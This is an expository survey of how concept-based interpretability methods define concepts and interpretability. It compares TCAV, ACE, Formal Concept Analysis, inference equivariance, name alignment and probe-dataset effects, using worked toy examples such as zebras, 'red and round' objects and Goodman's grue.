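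All four hard cases are functions. The value of "striped or photographed on a Tuesday" is the larger of the values for "striped" and "photographed on a Tuesday". The input must include the date, because otherwise two identical pictures from different days would get the same value. Even the four objects of the toy model allow 2^4 = 16 different yes-or-no concepts, and few of these have a short name.

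"Zebra" is the most awkward case, because the network's own probability for "zebra" is a function from pictures to numbers between 0 and 1 and so counts as a concept. If C contains this function, a sum with that single term reproduces the network's output exactly but explains nothing. The definition excludes very little, mainly comparisons such as "has more stripes than", which need two pictures at once.

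Human judgement enters only when someone decides which functions to put into C. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) makes that judgement part of the definition of a concept, which it describes as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human defines. This definition excludes arbitrary functions in principle, but provides no test for identifying them.

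*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a "virtual neuron", a function that takes the activations h at some layer and returns a number, where a positive number means that the concept is active. For TCAV, the function is v·h + b. For a concept bottleneck model, it returns one entry of the bottleneck layer. For ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with stored prototypes, it measures closeness to a prototype. The definition covers methods with and without labels, for both text and images. Since two inputs with the same activations must get the same value, it excludes the Tuesday concept wherever the layer contains no information about the date. It still includes a vast number of functions that nobody could interpret, so Li and colleagues add a separate measure of readability.

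### A matched pair of objects and descriptions

Barbiero and colleagues start from a stricter definition, which they take from Formal Concept Analysis, a mathematical theory that derives concepts from tables of objects and their attributes. People can communicate "red" by using the word or by pointing at red things, and a concept should tie the two together. Given a set of objects and a set of descriptions, there are two maps:

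- β takes a set T of descriptions and returns all the objects that satisfy every description in T.
- γ takes a set M of objects and returns all the descriptions that are true of every object in M.

A concept is a pair (T, M) that satisfies M = β(T) and T = γ(M). This closure condition means that the descriptions in the pair pick out exactly its objects, and that those objects have exactly those descriptions in common.

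Take five photographs and four descriptions:

| Photograph | Striped | Animal | Has hooves | Taken on a Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tiger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deckchair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If T = {striped}, then β(T) is {zebra, tiger, deckchair}. The only description true of all three is "striped", so γ returns T and the pair is a concept. If T = {has hooves}, then β(T) is {zebra, horse, cow}, but all three are also animals. The concept is therefore the pair of {animal, has hooves} and {zebra, horse, cow}, and "has hooves" is not a concept by itself. The same check reveals a small error in an example from Barbiero and colleagues. They list "red" and "zero" as the descriptions of a concept, but the only object in their table that is both red and zero is also even, so "even" belongs in the set.

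"Zebra" is a concept here, although no column has that name, because the zebra photograph is the only one that satisfies all of "striped", "animal" and "has hooves". The closed pair includes a breakdown into simpler terms, which a bare function does not.

"Striped or taken on a Tuesday" is true of every photograph except the cow. The other four have no description in common, so γ returns the empty set. Every photograph trivially satisfies an empty set of descriptions, so β returns all five, including the cow. The pair is not closed, because closed pairs combine descriptions only with "and". The property would become a concept if someone added a column for it. "Taken on a Tuesday", which is true of the horse and the deckchair, is already a concept on its own.

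The texture with no name may appear clearly in several photographs, but those photographs form a concept only if some combination of the listed descriptions picks out exactly that set.

The concept "striped" depends on the table. Without the deckchair, the only striped photographs would be those of the zebra and the tiger, and the closed pair would have the descriptions "striped" and "animal". The concept therefore depends on human judgement, both in choosing the rows and columns and in deciding whether to write a 1 or a 0.

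To apply the definition to networks, Barbiero and colleagues replace membership in M with a probability, which gives the function g from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1. The function represents the objects but not the set of descriptions, which had excluded the Tuesday concept.

### A list of requirements

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, admit that a precise definition of a concept "is not easy" and instead list properties that a concept-based explanation should have:

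- Meaningfulness: each example of a concept has a meaning on its own, and different people associate similar meanings with it.
- Coherency: examples of a concept look similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the presence of the concept is necessary for the correct prediction of a class.

"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" lists requirements for a concept but does not claim that the list is complete. Its method, ACE, tries to meet these requirements without human labels. ACE cuts 50 pictures of a class into segments of various sizes and groups them by the similarity of the network's activations instead of a person's sense of similarity. It then discards segments that fit no group well and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores.

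Thirty people then checked the results for an image classifier. Shown six segments, one of them from a different concept, they picked out the odd one 99% of the time, compared with 97% for human-labelled concepts. Choosing between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, they judged the concept's segments more meaningful 95.6% of the time. Naming a concept was harder, and on average 56% of participants used the most frequent word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Ghorbani and colleagues take these results to show that the concepts have consistent meanings across individuals, but they set no threshold below which a concept would fail.

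"Striped" meets all three requirements for the class "zebra". "Striped or photographed on a Tuesday" fails coherency, since a plain photograph from a Tuesday doesn't look like a striped one. Coherency can also exclude useful concepts whose examples look different, such as "furniture" or "dangerous", and Ghorbani and colleagues concede that complex and abstract concepts may be difficult to extract. A texture with no name is coherent and may be important. Whether it is meaningful depends on what counts as associating similar meanings, since people might pick out the image that doesn't belong every time and still disagree about what to call the rest.

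If a concept has to be important, then what counts as a concept depends on the class, because "striped" may matter for zebras and not for fire engines. The most important concept need not be the most familiar one. For basketball pictures it was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey. TCAV scores show only that the class score would rise with more of a concept, not that the concept is necessary, so Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the network on pictures with concepts removed. Without the five most important concepts, the network misclassified over 80% of the pictures it had previously classified correctly.

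"Zebra" passes too, since zebras look alike and a picture must show one to belong to the class "zebra". But the network may apply the label differently from people. Ghorbani and colleagues scattered segments of a class's four most important concepts over blank pictures, and in 20 out of 100 classes the network still classified more than 80% of the pictures correctly. Zebra was one of those classes, although a person would hardly call loose patches of striped skin a zebra.

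ACE also returned some incoherent groups, though none ranked among the five most important for any class. In one case it found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similar scores. A person might merge them into "ocean". Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently. Bjøru and colleagues make the general point that methods that look for concepts without labels find what is important to the model, which people may not be able to interpret.

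### Measuring readability

Asking thirty people about every candidate concept is expensive, since a language model can have thousands. Li and colleagues therefore tried to estimate readability, meaning how well people can understand a concept, automatically. Their measure focuses on coherency. They run a language model on many texts and collect the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which a concept is most active, along with the surrounding words that influence it most. A second model turns each word into a vector that reflects its meaning, and the score depends on how similar these vectors are. They score the output in the same way, using the tokens the language model is most likely to produce when they set the concept to be highly active.

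Three people rated 200 concepts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Of these, 100 were individual units of the network and 100 were directions from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions). The raters agreed fairly well with one another, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.68 for input words and 0.75 for output words. In an alternative method, GPT-4 summarises the texts that activate a concept and then predicts activations from the summary. This method's scores correlated with the ratings about as well for input words, at 0.70, but it cost around a dollar per concept and gave less stable results when repeated.

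One of the most readable sparse autoencoder concepts responded to "north", "west", "eastern" and similar words, while one of the least readable responded to "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician". The tests used small models, mainly one with 70 million parameters. Li and colleagues recommend the readability measure for filtering large numbers of concepts, and human evaluation where more rigour is needed.

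The score can miss some of what a concept responds to because it compares only the most active words. Suppose a version of the Tuesday concept responds to dozens of words about stripes and dozens about Tuesdays, and the score compares its ten most active words, five of each kind. Words from the same group have a similarity of 0.8 and words from different groups 0.1. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are within a group and 25 are across groups, so the average similarity is (20 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.1)/45, or about 0.41, which is clearly worse than 0.8. But if the concept responds a little more strongly to the words about stripes, the ten most active words may all be about stripes. The score then returns to 0.8 and doesn't show that the concept also responds to words about Tuesdays.

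Readable concepts also need to be checked against the network. Li and colleagues measured a concept's faithfulness by how much the output changed when they altered the concept's activation, and found that the correlation between faithfulness and readability was at most 0.3.

### The same cases under different definitions

| Definition | Striped | Zebra | Striped or photographed on a Tuesday | Texture with no name |
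|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direction | If a flat boundary separates it | Yes, in the last layer of a zebra classifier | Rarely | If the network responds to it |
| Function | Yes | Yes | If the input includes the date | Yes |
| Closed pair | If the table has a suitable range of objects | If the descriptions single it out | Only with its own column | Usually only with its own column |
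| Requirements | For classes where it matters | Yes | No | Depends on whether people must agree on a name |

All five definitions treat a concept as something that sorts inputs, which is what the concept map g requires. All five also require someone to choose the examples, the table or the people who judge the results. But they can disagree about whether a given network has a given concept. In the square of tigers, zebras, lions and cows, an analyst who looks for a direction will report that the network has no concept of "striped", while one who looks for a region will find the concept in the same activations.

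Only the importance requirement depends on what the network is for. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2022) compares a network that distinguishes zebras from horses with one that recognises individual zebras. For the first network, an expert can refine "zebra" into "horse-like" and "striped". For the second, "zebra" is true of every input, so it cannot explain any difference in the output, and useful concepts include "scar" and "blurred stripes".

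The definitions differ most clearly on the unnamed texture. If examples are enough to define a concept, it is as good a concept as "striped". It usually cannot appear in a table of descriptions until someone adds a column for it, perhaps under the heading "texture 17". That heading would satisfy the closure condition, although a reader would learn nothing from it without the pictures.

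## Defining interpretability by a user's concepts and reasoning

A heading such as "texture 17" might be useful only to the radiologist who chose it. Several recent proposals therefore define interpretability relative to a user. They start from an informal idea close to simulatability. *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning*, a set of tutorial slides by Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga, quotes a 2016 version in which a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Testing this requires specifying what the user starts from, how the user reasons, and when two results count as the same.

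### Two routes to the same result

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) illustrates the idea with Donald Duck, who is cold and has lost the manual for his thermostat. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a display that runs from 0 to 10. Neither corresponds directly to his own ideas of warm and cold, but the match is close enough for him to work out which numbers mean warm and which mean cold, and then predict what the wheel will do.

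Barbiero and colleagues turned this into a formal definition in 2025. One can picture it as a square. The model's input is at the top left and its output at the top right, and an arrow m, the model, leads from one to the other. At the bottom left is the input as the user would describe it, and at the bottom right is the user's conclusion. The arrow between these two, h, is the user's own reasoning. On each side, a translation τ leads down from the model's numbers to the user's terms. The model is interpretable to this user if both routes from the top left to the bottom right give the same result for every input x:

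h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)).

Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes, and Barbiero and colleagues call the property inference equivariance. Their example is a model that receives two numbers for each object:

| Object | X₁ | X₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero that is not red | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One that is not red | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The translation maps X₁ to "one", X₂ to "red" and the output to "even". For the zero that is not red, the model turns (0, 0) into 1, which translates to "even: yes". If the input is translated first, (0, 0) becomes "one: no, red: no", and the user concludes that the number is even. The two results agree for this object and for the other two. The user's inference works only because every digit in the collection is a zero or a one. If the collection included a three, "not a one" would no longer imply "even".

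The definition is close to the scheme f(g(x)). The translation of the input corresponds to the concept map g, and h corresponds to the combining function f. But h has to match how this user actually reasons, while f can be any function an analyst builds from the allowed operations.

Barbiero and colleagues conclude from this that interpretability comes in degrees, because the two routes may agree for some inputs and not for others. They also conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, since this requires only that some translation and some h make the square commute. They compare the search for the translation and h to science, in which people observe an unknown function and form hypotheses about it. A suitable h may exist even if a given user cannot reason that way, so the definition is informative only when we specify the user.

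### From pixels to a few concepts

The two routes have to agree for every possible input, and there are usually too many inputs to check. A picture of 10 × 10 pixels, each black or white, can take 2^100 forms, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Barbiero and colleagues mistakenly write that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10^80. Checking every form would still take about 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second. Checking only the training pictures is feasible but doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones.

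Their solution is to put a set of concepts, C, between the picture, X, and the output, Y. The concepts must be far fewer than the pixels but preserve nearly all the information the pixels contain about the output, that is, I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X). Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A user who knows the concept values then learns almost nothing more about the output from the pixels. For K yes-or-no concepts, the user has to check at most 2^K cases, compared with 2^D for D black-and-white pixels. Each check covers every picture with the same concept values.

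They also require the translation of each concept to be sound. They define a concept by matched pairs of objects and descriptions, and a sound translation preserves those pairs. If an object satisfies the model's term, it must also satisfy the user's term. For example, translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it into "unum", the Latin for "one", is not, because a red zero is not a one.

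A theorem in the same paper states that a user can verify interpretability in fewer steps than the full table of pixels requires if and only if such a set of concepts exists and the translations are sound. The "only if" holds when the user checks the table row by row. But if the user knows that both routes around the square are weighted sums of the same 100 pixels, plus a constant, then 101 well-chosen pictures are enough, because they determine the weights and the constant. Knowing the form of a model can therefore save as much work as having good concepts.

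The smaller table also covers only the step from concepts to output. A radiologist can go through all the combinations of "bone spur" and nine other concepts, but she can't learn from them whether the network finds bone spurs in the same x-rays as she does. That depends on how the network gets from pixels to concepts, which she can test only on a sample of x-rays.

### Four conditions

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, keep inference equivariance but no longer consider it enough, because a user might predict a model's outputs without understanding its internal behaviour. They add three conditions and call all four symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves something else the same. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which takes a similar approach, gives the example of changing z to −z, which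 leaves the absolute value |z| the same.

In the new version, inference equivariance refers to a class of mental models, which covers all the ways the user can reason. A model fails this condition if none of these mental models predicts its outputs.

Information invariance requires a smaller representation between input and output that keeps everything relevant to the output and discards the rest, such as the brightness of single pixels when the task is to tell cats from dogs. This excludes methods that score the original inputs, and Barbiero and colleagues count LIME among them. LIME's short list of words may explain the output for one text, but the same few words may not determine the output for other texts.

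Under concept-closure invariance, the model's variables must have the same meaning as the user's terms, so that "red" in the model matches "red" for the user. By this standard, a decision tree over individual pixels is not interpretable. Such a tree might test whether pixel 4,017 is bright and then whether pixel 912 is. The tree is simulatable, since a person could follow each step by hand, but most people would not know what in the picture led to the answer. The conclusion also depends on the user, because "pixel 4,017 is bright" is a useful concept for a technician who looks for faulty pixels in a camera sensor.

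Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class that the user can reason about. If the user can reason only in sums, the model must be linear. This condition excludes sparse autoencoders. It also excludes concept-based models that use an unrestricted neural network to predict the output from the concepts, such as the x-ray grader of Koh and colleagues, whose f has three layers. Some fields impose their own structure. In medical risk scoring, for example, doctors may require that an increase in a risk factor never lowers the score. Barbiero and colleagues regard unrestricted networks as uninterpretable in this setting, however accurate they are.

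To show how structural invariance depends on the user, they describe a student and a researcher who examine the same model. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 with probability

σ(α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If α = 4 and β = −2, the probability is about 0.88 when exactly one input is 1, and about 0.12 otherwise.

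The student can reason only with formulas of the form σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). No choice of weights reproduces the model, for the same reason that no weighted sum computes "exactly one of red and round". The researcher can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. She can therefore write σ(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 8 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2). The expression inside σ is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and −2 when both or neither are, as in the model. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

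The conclusion about the student depends on a stipulation about how he can reason. A real student could memorise the four cases in a minute and predict the model's output as well as the researcher does.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises two objections to defining interpretability by symmetries. The first is that the framework does not make clear how violating a symmetry leads to concrete failures of existing methods. Barbiero and colleagues list methods that violate each condition, but a user cannot tell from the list which wrong conclusions to expect from LIME or from a tree over pixels. The second is that preferring structure that people can interpret risks a "streetlight effect", in which researchers look only where it is easy to see. For example, a network may rely on a texture that has no name, and an analyst who accepts only familiar concepts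 could overlook it even if it changes many outputs.

### Swapped meanings

The two routes can agree even when the model's concepts have misleading names. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model has two concepts with Latin labels, "nulla" (zero) and "unum" (one), and an output "par" (even). For a picture of a zero, it sets "nulla" to 0, "unum" to 1 and "par" to 1. Suppose the translation maps "unum" to "zero" and "nulla" to "one". The user then sees that "zero" is active and "one" is not, and concludes that the number is even, which agrees with the translated output. The translation is also sound, because "unum" is active on exactly the pictures that show a zero. But someone who takes the Latin labels literally will think that the model has classified the picture as a one.

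What Barbiero and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut arises when the data fit several ways of assigning meanings to the concepts and give no reason to prefer the right one.

In this case, the dictionary meanings would at least make the user suspicious, since they imply that one is an even number. The toy model that outputs 1 for "exactly one of red and round" gives no such clue. If we swap its concept values for "red" and "round", every output stays the same, although the values for the red cube now mean "round but not red". The outputs also stay the same if we reverse both values, so that "red" is 1 for blue objects and "round" is 1 for cubes. The two labels can be in either order, and each can be reversed or not, which gives eight possible assignments. Four of them give the correct output for every object.

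Information about the concepts can exclude the three wrong assignments, even though more data about the outputs cannot. In the toy model, the correct concept values for two objects are enough. Knowing that the red cube is red and not round excludes two of the wrong assignments. The third, which both swaps and reverses the labels, gets the red cube right but makes the red ball neither red nor round, so knowing the ball's correct values excludes it.

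Barbiero and colleagues describe two ways to use such information. The first fixes the translation before training, as concept bottleneck models do. The second looks for the concepts after training with a probe, a classifier like the one behind a concept activation vector. In the Latin example, the probe would show that "unum" matches "zero", and the analyst could correct the label.

### The name-transfer game

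Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, had earlier based an account of interpretability on the problem of attaching the right names. In their account, a machine and a person observe the same input. The machine converts it into internal values, and the person describes it with concepts such as colour and shape. These concepts need not match the factors that produced the input. For example, most people don't understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but they understand "red". Marconato and colleagues therefore call a person's own concepts "understandable by definition".

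To name the machine's values after her own concepts, the person plays a game in which she has a knob for each concept and watches the values while she turns one. If she turns "colour" and can tell which value changes and how, she can call that value "colour". This game would reveal the swapped labels in the toy model, because turning "red" would change the red cube into a blue cube and she would see the value labelled "round" change.

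In the simplest case, where she can turn each knob without affecting the others, two conditions define alignment between the person's concepts and the machine's values:

- Each machine value depends on only one of the person's concepts. As long as that concept stays fixed, the value does not change, whatever happens to the others.
- As the concept increases, the machine value on average always rises or always falls.

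Researchers use the term "disentanglement" for the condition about dependence, and Marconato and colleagues show that it is not enough for alignment. Suppose a machine value depends only on size but represents the sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 1, 4 and 2. The person could tell that the value relates to size but could not guess how it would change if the object were slightly larger. The condition about rising and falling excludes such codes. It still permits a value that falls as redness increases, which the person can recognise as "not red" when she turns the knob.

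Alignment also reduces the number of examples a person needs to name the machine's values. If the values are already aligned with her concepts, she has to change each value only once, so the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of concepts, ℓ. If the machine mixes yes-or-no concepts in a complicated but reversible way, she may need up to 2^ℓ examples. For the ten x-ray concepts, she would need about ten examples in the first case and up to 1,024 in the second.

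Marconato and colleagues relax the definition for concepts that belong together. A person might describe an object's position by how far across and how far up it is, while the machine stores a distance and an angle. The machine's values match her concepts only as a pair. The definition allows this if she can follow the conversion, which depends on her knowledge and cognitive limits. A conversion that mixes "nose shape" with "sky colour" would probably be too confusing. They suggest user studies to measure how well people can follow a conversion.

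Aligned names can still mislead a person who expects one concept to influence another. Someone who knows that heating metal changes its colour will expect a change to the machine's value for temperature to affect its value for colour, but the machine may store the two independently. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues add a stronger requirement, called causal abstraction, that changes to the person's concepts and the corresponding changes inside the machine must have matching effects.

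In the square, the name-transfer game concerns the translation, while Barbiero and colleagues also require the user's reasoning to reproduce the model's output. They say that earlier work, including that of Marconato and colleagues, paid less attention to how models get from concepts to outputs. They also consider it an advantage that their definition needs no causal model of how the inputs arise. But without knobs to turn, a user can mistake swapped names for correct ones, and needs concept labels or a probe to find the mistake.

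A person can misread an explanation if they are inattentive or if it contains too much information, so Marconato and colleagues do not claim that alignment guarantees understanding. Alignment also doesn't have to be perfect, since people often communicate successfully despite differing slightly about what words mean. Only the concepts that appear in explanations have to match, and perhaps only some of their values. For example, if a model classifies apples as ripe or unripe, its "red" should match the user's, but its "blue" may not need to.

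### What the definitions assume about the user

Both accounts need a description of the user to classify a model. Marconato and colleagues start from the person's concepts, and Barbiero and colleagues from a class of mental models with properties such as linearity or sparsity, "which are assumed to be given". Neither account derives these from anything more basic, so both could be accused of circularity. Even if the definitions aren't circular, anyone applying them has to find out which concepts and mental models a real person has.

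Marconato and colleagues argue that concept labels should come from the particular user. Crowdworkers usually lack the expertise for tasks such as medical diagnosis, and labels from online sources may mix different people's meanings or omit a concept the user needs. To limit the labeling work, they suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the user. One could also ask the user only about the least aligned concepts, but Marconato and colleagues do not yet have a method for estimating alignment without a full set of labels.

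Mental models are probably harder to elicit than concepts. Few people could say whether they reason in sums or in trees, and experiments like Mutahar and Miller's compare the average performance of groups, not the full range of what one person can do. *The Standard Interpretable Model* makes the assumptions about the user more explicit by specifying a "bounded formal user", for whom an interpretable model must satisfy three premises: concept alignment, formal interaction and bounded reasoning. Empirical studies would have to test how well this idealised user represents an actual doctor or student.

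Both the tutorial and the 2026 paper quote Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023): "There is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Barbiero and colleagues reply that this describes the current state of the field, in which researchers list desirable properties without agreeing on principles. They argue that many of these properties follow from their four conditions. Three of the conditions refer explicitly to a human user, so in their view the definition can be universal even though what counts as interpretable differs from user to user.

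The reply is convincing about the form of the definition. One can define "affordable" for everybody as "costing no more than the buyer can spend", even though the same car is affordable only to some buyers. But the definition of "affordable" is useful because a buyer can look up how much money she has, and nobody can yet look up a user's class of mental models. Barbiero and colleagues had themselves described their definition as "not universal" in 2025.

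Barbiero and colleagues also consider the objection that symmetries may not capture everything people mean by interpretability. For example, researchers disagree about what makes an explanation simple, so it is not yet clear whether the four conditions cover simplicity. Barbiero and colleagues answer that they can refine the conditions or add new ones when someone identifies a missing property. This makes the framework flexible but harder to refute, since they could respond to any counterexample by adding a fifth condition. They hypothesize that four conditions are enough, and ask other researchers to test this by deriving existing criteria from the four.

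## How the choice of concepts changes the explanation

Simplicity is hard to define partly because an explanation is simple only relative to a set of concepts. With "red" and "round" as the concepts, no weighted sum with a threshold could explain the toy model exactly, and an exact decision tree needed four leaves. With a different pair of concepts, a single condition explains the same model.

### "Matched" instead of "round"

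Suppose another user sorts objects by whether they are "matched" rather than whether they are round. An object is matched if it is both red and round, or neither red nor round.

| Object | Red | Round | Matched | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cube | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue ball | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue cube | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Her concept set, "red" and "matched", is as small as ours and contains the same information, because each object still has its own pair of values. In her terms, the model outputs 1 for every object that is not matched. The weighted sum 1 − matched and a tree with one question both give this output exactly.

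She would have trouble with a model that we find trivial. If a model outputs 1 for round objects and 0 for the others, we need one question, but she needs four leaves:

```
Is it red?
├── yes → Is it matched?
│         ├── yes → 1
│         └── no  → 0
└── no  → Is it matched?
          ├── yes → 0
          └── no  → 1
```

Logic alone doesn't make either "round" or "matched" the basic concept, because each can be defined from the other and "red" in the same way. An object is matched if and only if it is both red and round or neither, and it is round if and only if it is both red and matched or neither. If we object that "matched" is a compound of two simpler properties, someone who starts with "red" and "matched" can make the same objection to "round".

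The two explanations also differ on whether colour matters. If we change "red" and keep "round" fixed, the output always changes, so we conclude that colour always matters. If she changes "red" and keeps "matched" fixed, the red ball becomes a blue cube, or the red cube becomes a blue ball. The output never changes, so she concludes that colour never matters. Both conclusions are correct, because what it means to change only the colour depends on the other concepts in the set.

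### Grue and description length

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar argument in the 1950s with the invented words "grue" and "bleen". A thing is grue if someone has examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody has examined it before then and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. "Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", which for them means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman wanted to know why we expect future emeralds to be green and not grue, since every emerald examined so far is both. His example also shows that the length of a definition depends on the words one starts with. (Whether the world itself favours "green" is a separate question.)

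A theorem about computer programs limits how much the choice of language can matter. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Write K_A(x) for this length in the programming language A and K_B(x) for the length in the language B. If both are general-purpose languages, someone can write an interpreter in A that runs any program written in B. Suppose the interpreter is c bits long. Placing it in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so

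K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

The same argument works in the other direction, with its own constant. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently found this result, the invariance theorem, in the 1960s. The constant c does not depend on x, so for strings that need programs of millions of bits, an interpreter of 10,000 bits makes little difference.

Explanations that people can read are much shorter than that. Picking one concept from a list of 1,024 takes ten bits, so a rule that mentions ten concepts needs about 100 bits, plus a few for the weights. If the constant is 10,000 bits, the theorem allows a rule to take 100 bits in one language and 10,100 in another, so it cannot be used to determine which of two short explanations is simpler.

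The theorem also requires languages in which one can write an interpreter, which rules out small trees and weighted sums. Without an interpreter, the gap can grow without limit. Consider a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of k yes-or-no concepts are present. Changing any one of them changes the output, so every path through a decision tree has to test all k, and the tree has 2^k leaves, or 1,024 for ten concepts. Another user might have the first of the original concepts, plus "an odd number of the first two", "an odd number of the first three" and so on up to ten. Her ten concepts carry the same information as the original ten, but her tree only has to test the last one.

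The comparison is fairer if the length of each explanation includes any definitions the reader needs. A reader who knows only "red" and "round" has to learn what "matched" means before she can use the explanation "not matched", and the definition is as long as the tree it replaces. The new word saves effort only if she already knows it or will use it again. Learning new concepts does seem to take human readers effort, since Lage and colleagues found that new concepts affected people's performance more than repeated mentions of a variable did. Requiring human-level concepts, which the intended user already understands, therefore also determines which definitions can be left out of the count.

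### The question behind an explanation

In applied work, the concept set usually comes with the software. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, study the step that translates raw data into concepts people can understand, which corresponds to the concept map g. They argue that this step controls how complex an explanation seems, restricts what type it can be, and defines the question it answers. Yet researchers commonly assume the representation is given, or reuse one from earlier work without asking whether it suits the problem.

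Methods like LIME switch concepts off and measure how the output changes. For a text, the concepts can be single words or groups of words. Suppose a film review contains the phrase "not bad". If each word is a concept, removing "not" shows what the model would output if the phrase were just "bad". If the whole phrase is one concept, removing it shows what the model would output without the remark. For a positive review, these two outputs could be very different.

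Images are harder because an ordinary classifier cannot process a picture with a hole in it. LIME therefore fills each patch it removes with the patch's average colour, which tests what the model would output if the patch were flat but had the same overall colour. A patch of clear blue sky barely changes when filled this way, so the sky could appear unimportant even if the model relies on it heavily. Sokol and Flach found that the fill colour and patch size both affect the explanation. They also warn that patches found by tracing edges may not correspond to anything meaningful to a person.

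When the data are tables of numbers, the boundaries between groups can reverse an explanation. Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant aged 35 or over, and applicants are spread evenly between 20 and 60. An analyst divides them into four ten-year groups and explains the decision about a 36-year-old with the concept "aged 30 to 40". The model approves half of this group and two thirds of everyone else, so a linear explanation gives the concept a weight of 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. The applicant concludes that her age counted against her, although the model approved her because of it. If the analyst instead fits the explanation to a sample in which everyone in her group is over 35, the weight becomes 1 − 2/3 = +1/3 for the same model and applicant.

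Sokol and Flach warn that grouping values can lose the model's exact boundary and that the result can be manipulated through the sample. They recommend using the model's outputs to choose the groups, for instance with a decision tree, and using at most three groups per variable. In the example, this would put the boundary at 35 and give the concept "35 or over" a weight of 1. However, the concepts would then depend partly on the model, and the model's boundaries may fall in places that mean nothing to the user.

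### One network explained with two sets of pictures

For image classifiers, the concept set usually depends on which pictures people have already labelled. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much an explanation is affected by the choice of probe dataset, the labelled pictures used to produce it. They explained the same network, which assigns photographs to 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets have labels for objects and their parts.

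They compared three kinds of explanation. The simplest was a weighted sum that predicts the network's output from the concept labels, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts low. They picked ten scenes at random and listed the concepts with the largest weights. Four of the scenes show the range:

| Scene | Main concepts with ADE20k | Main concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
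| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

They also used NetDissect, a method that labels each unit of a network with the concept that activates it most strongly. It labeled 123 units under both datasets, and for about half of them the two labels were very different (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the supplement). Unit 239, for example, was a "pool table" unit under ADE20k and a "horse" unit under Pascal. Only seven of the 69 units passed the method's threshold for both of their labels, so few of them seem to respond to both concepts. Other pairs of labels differ only in wording, such as "autobus" and "bus", so switching datasets changed the vocabulary as well as the pictures.

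Ramaswamy and colleagues compared concept activation vectors for the same 32 concepts, learned from two different datasets. The cosine similarity between the two vectors for each concept, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only about 0.08. In a layer of 512 units, like the one they used, two random vectors typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. But both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with average scores of 92 and 88 on a scale where guessing gives 50.

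Two vectors can have a low similarity and still give every picture the same concept value. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but they give equal concept values if the two units always have equal activations. They can still lead to different TCAV scores. For a picture whose class score has the gradient (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2 for the first vector and −1 for the second. Measuring how far the concept values differ requires applying both vectors to the same pictures.

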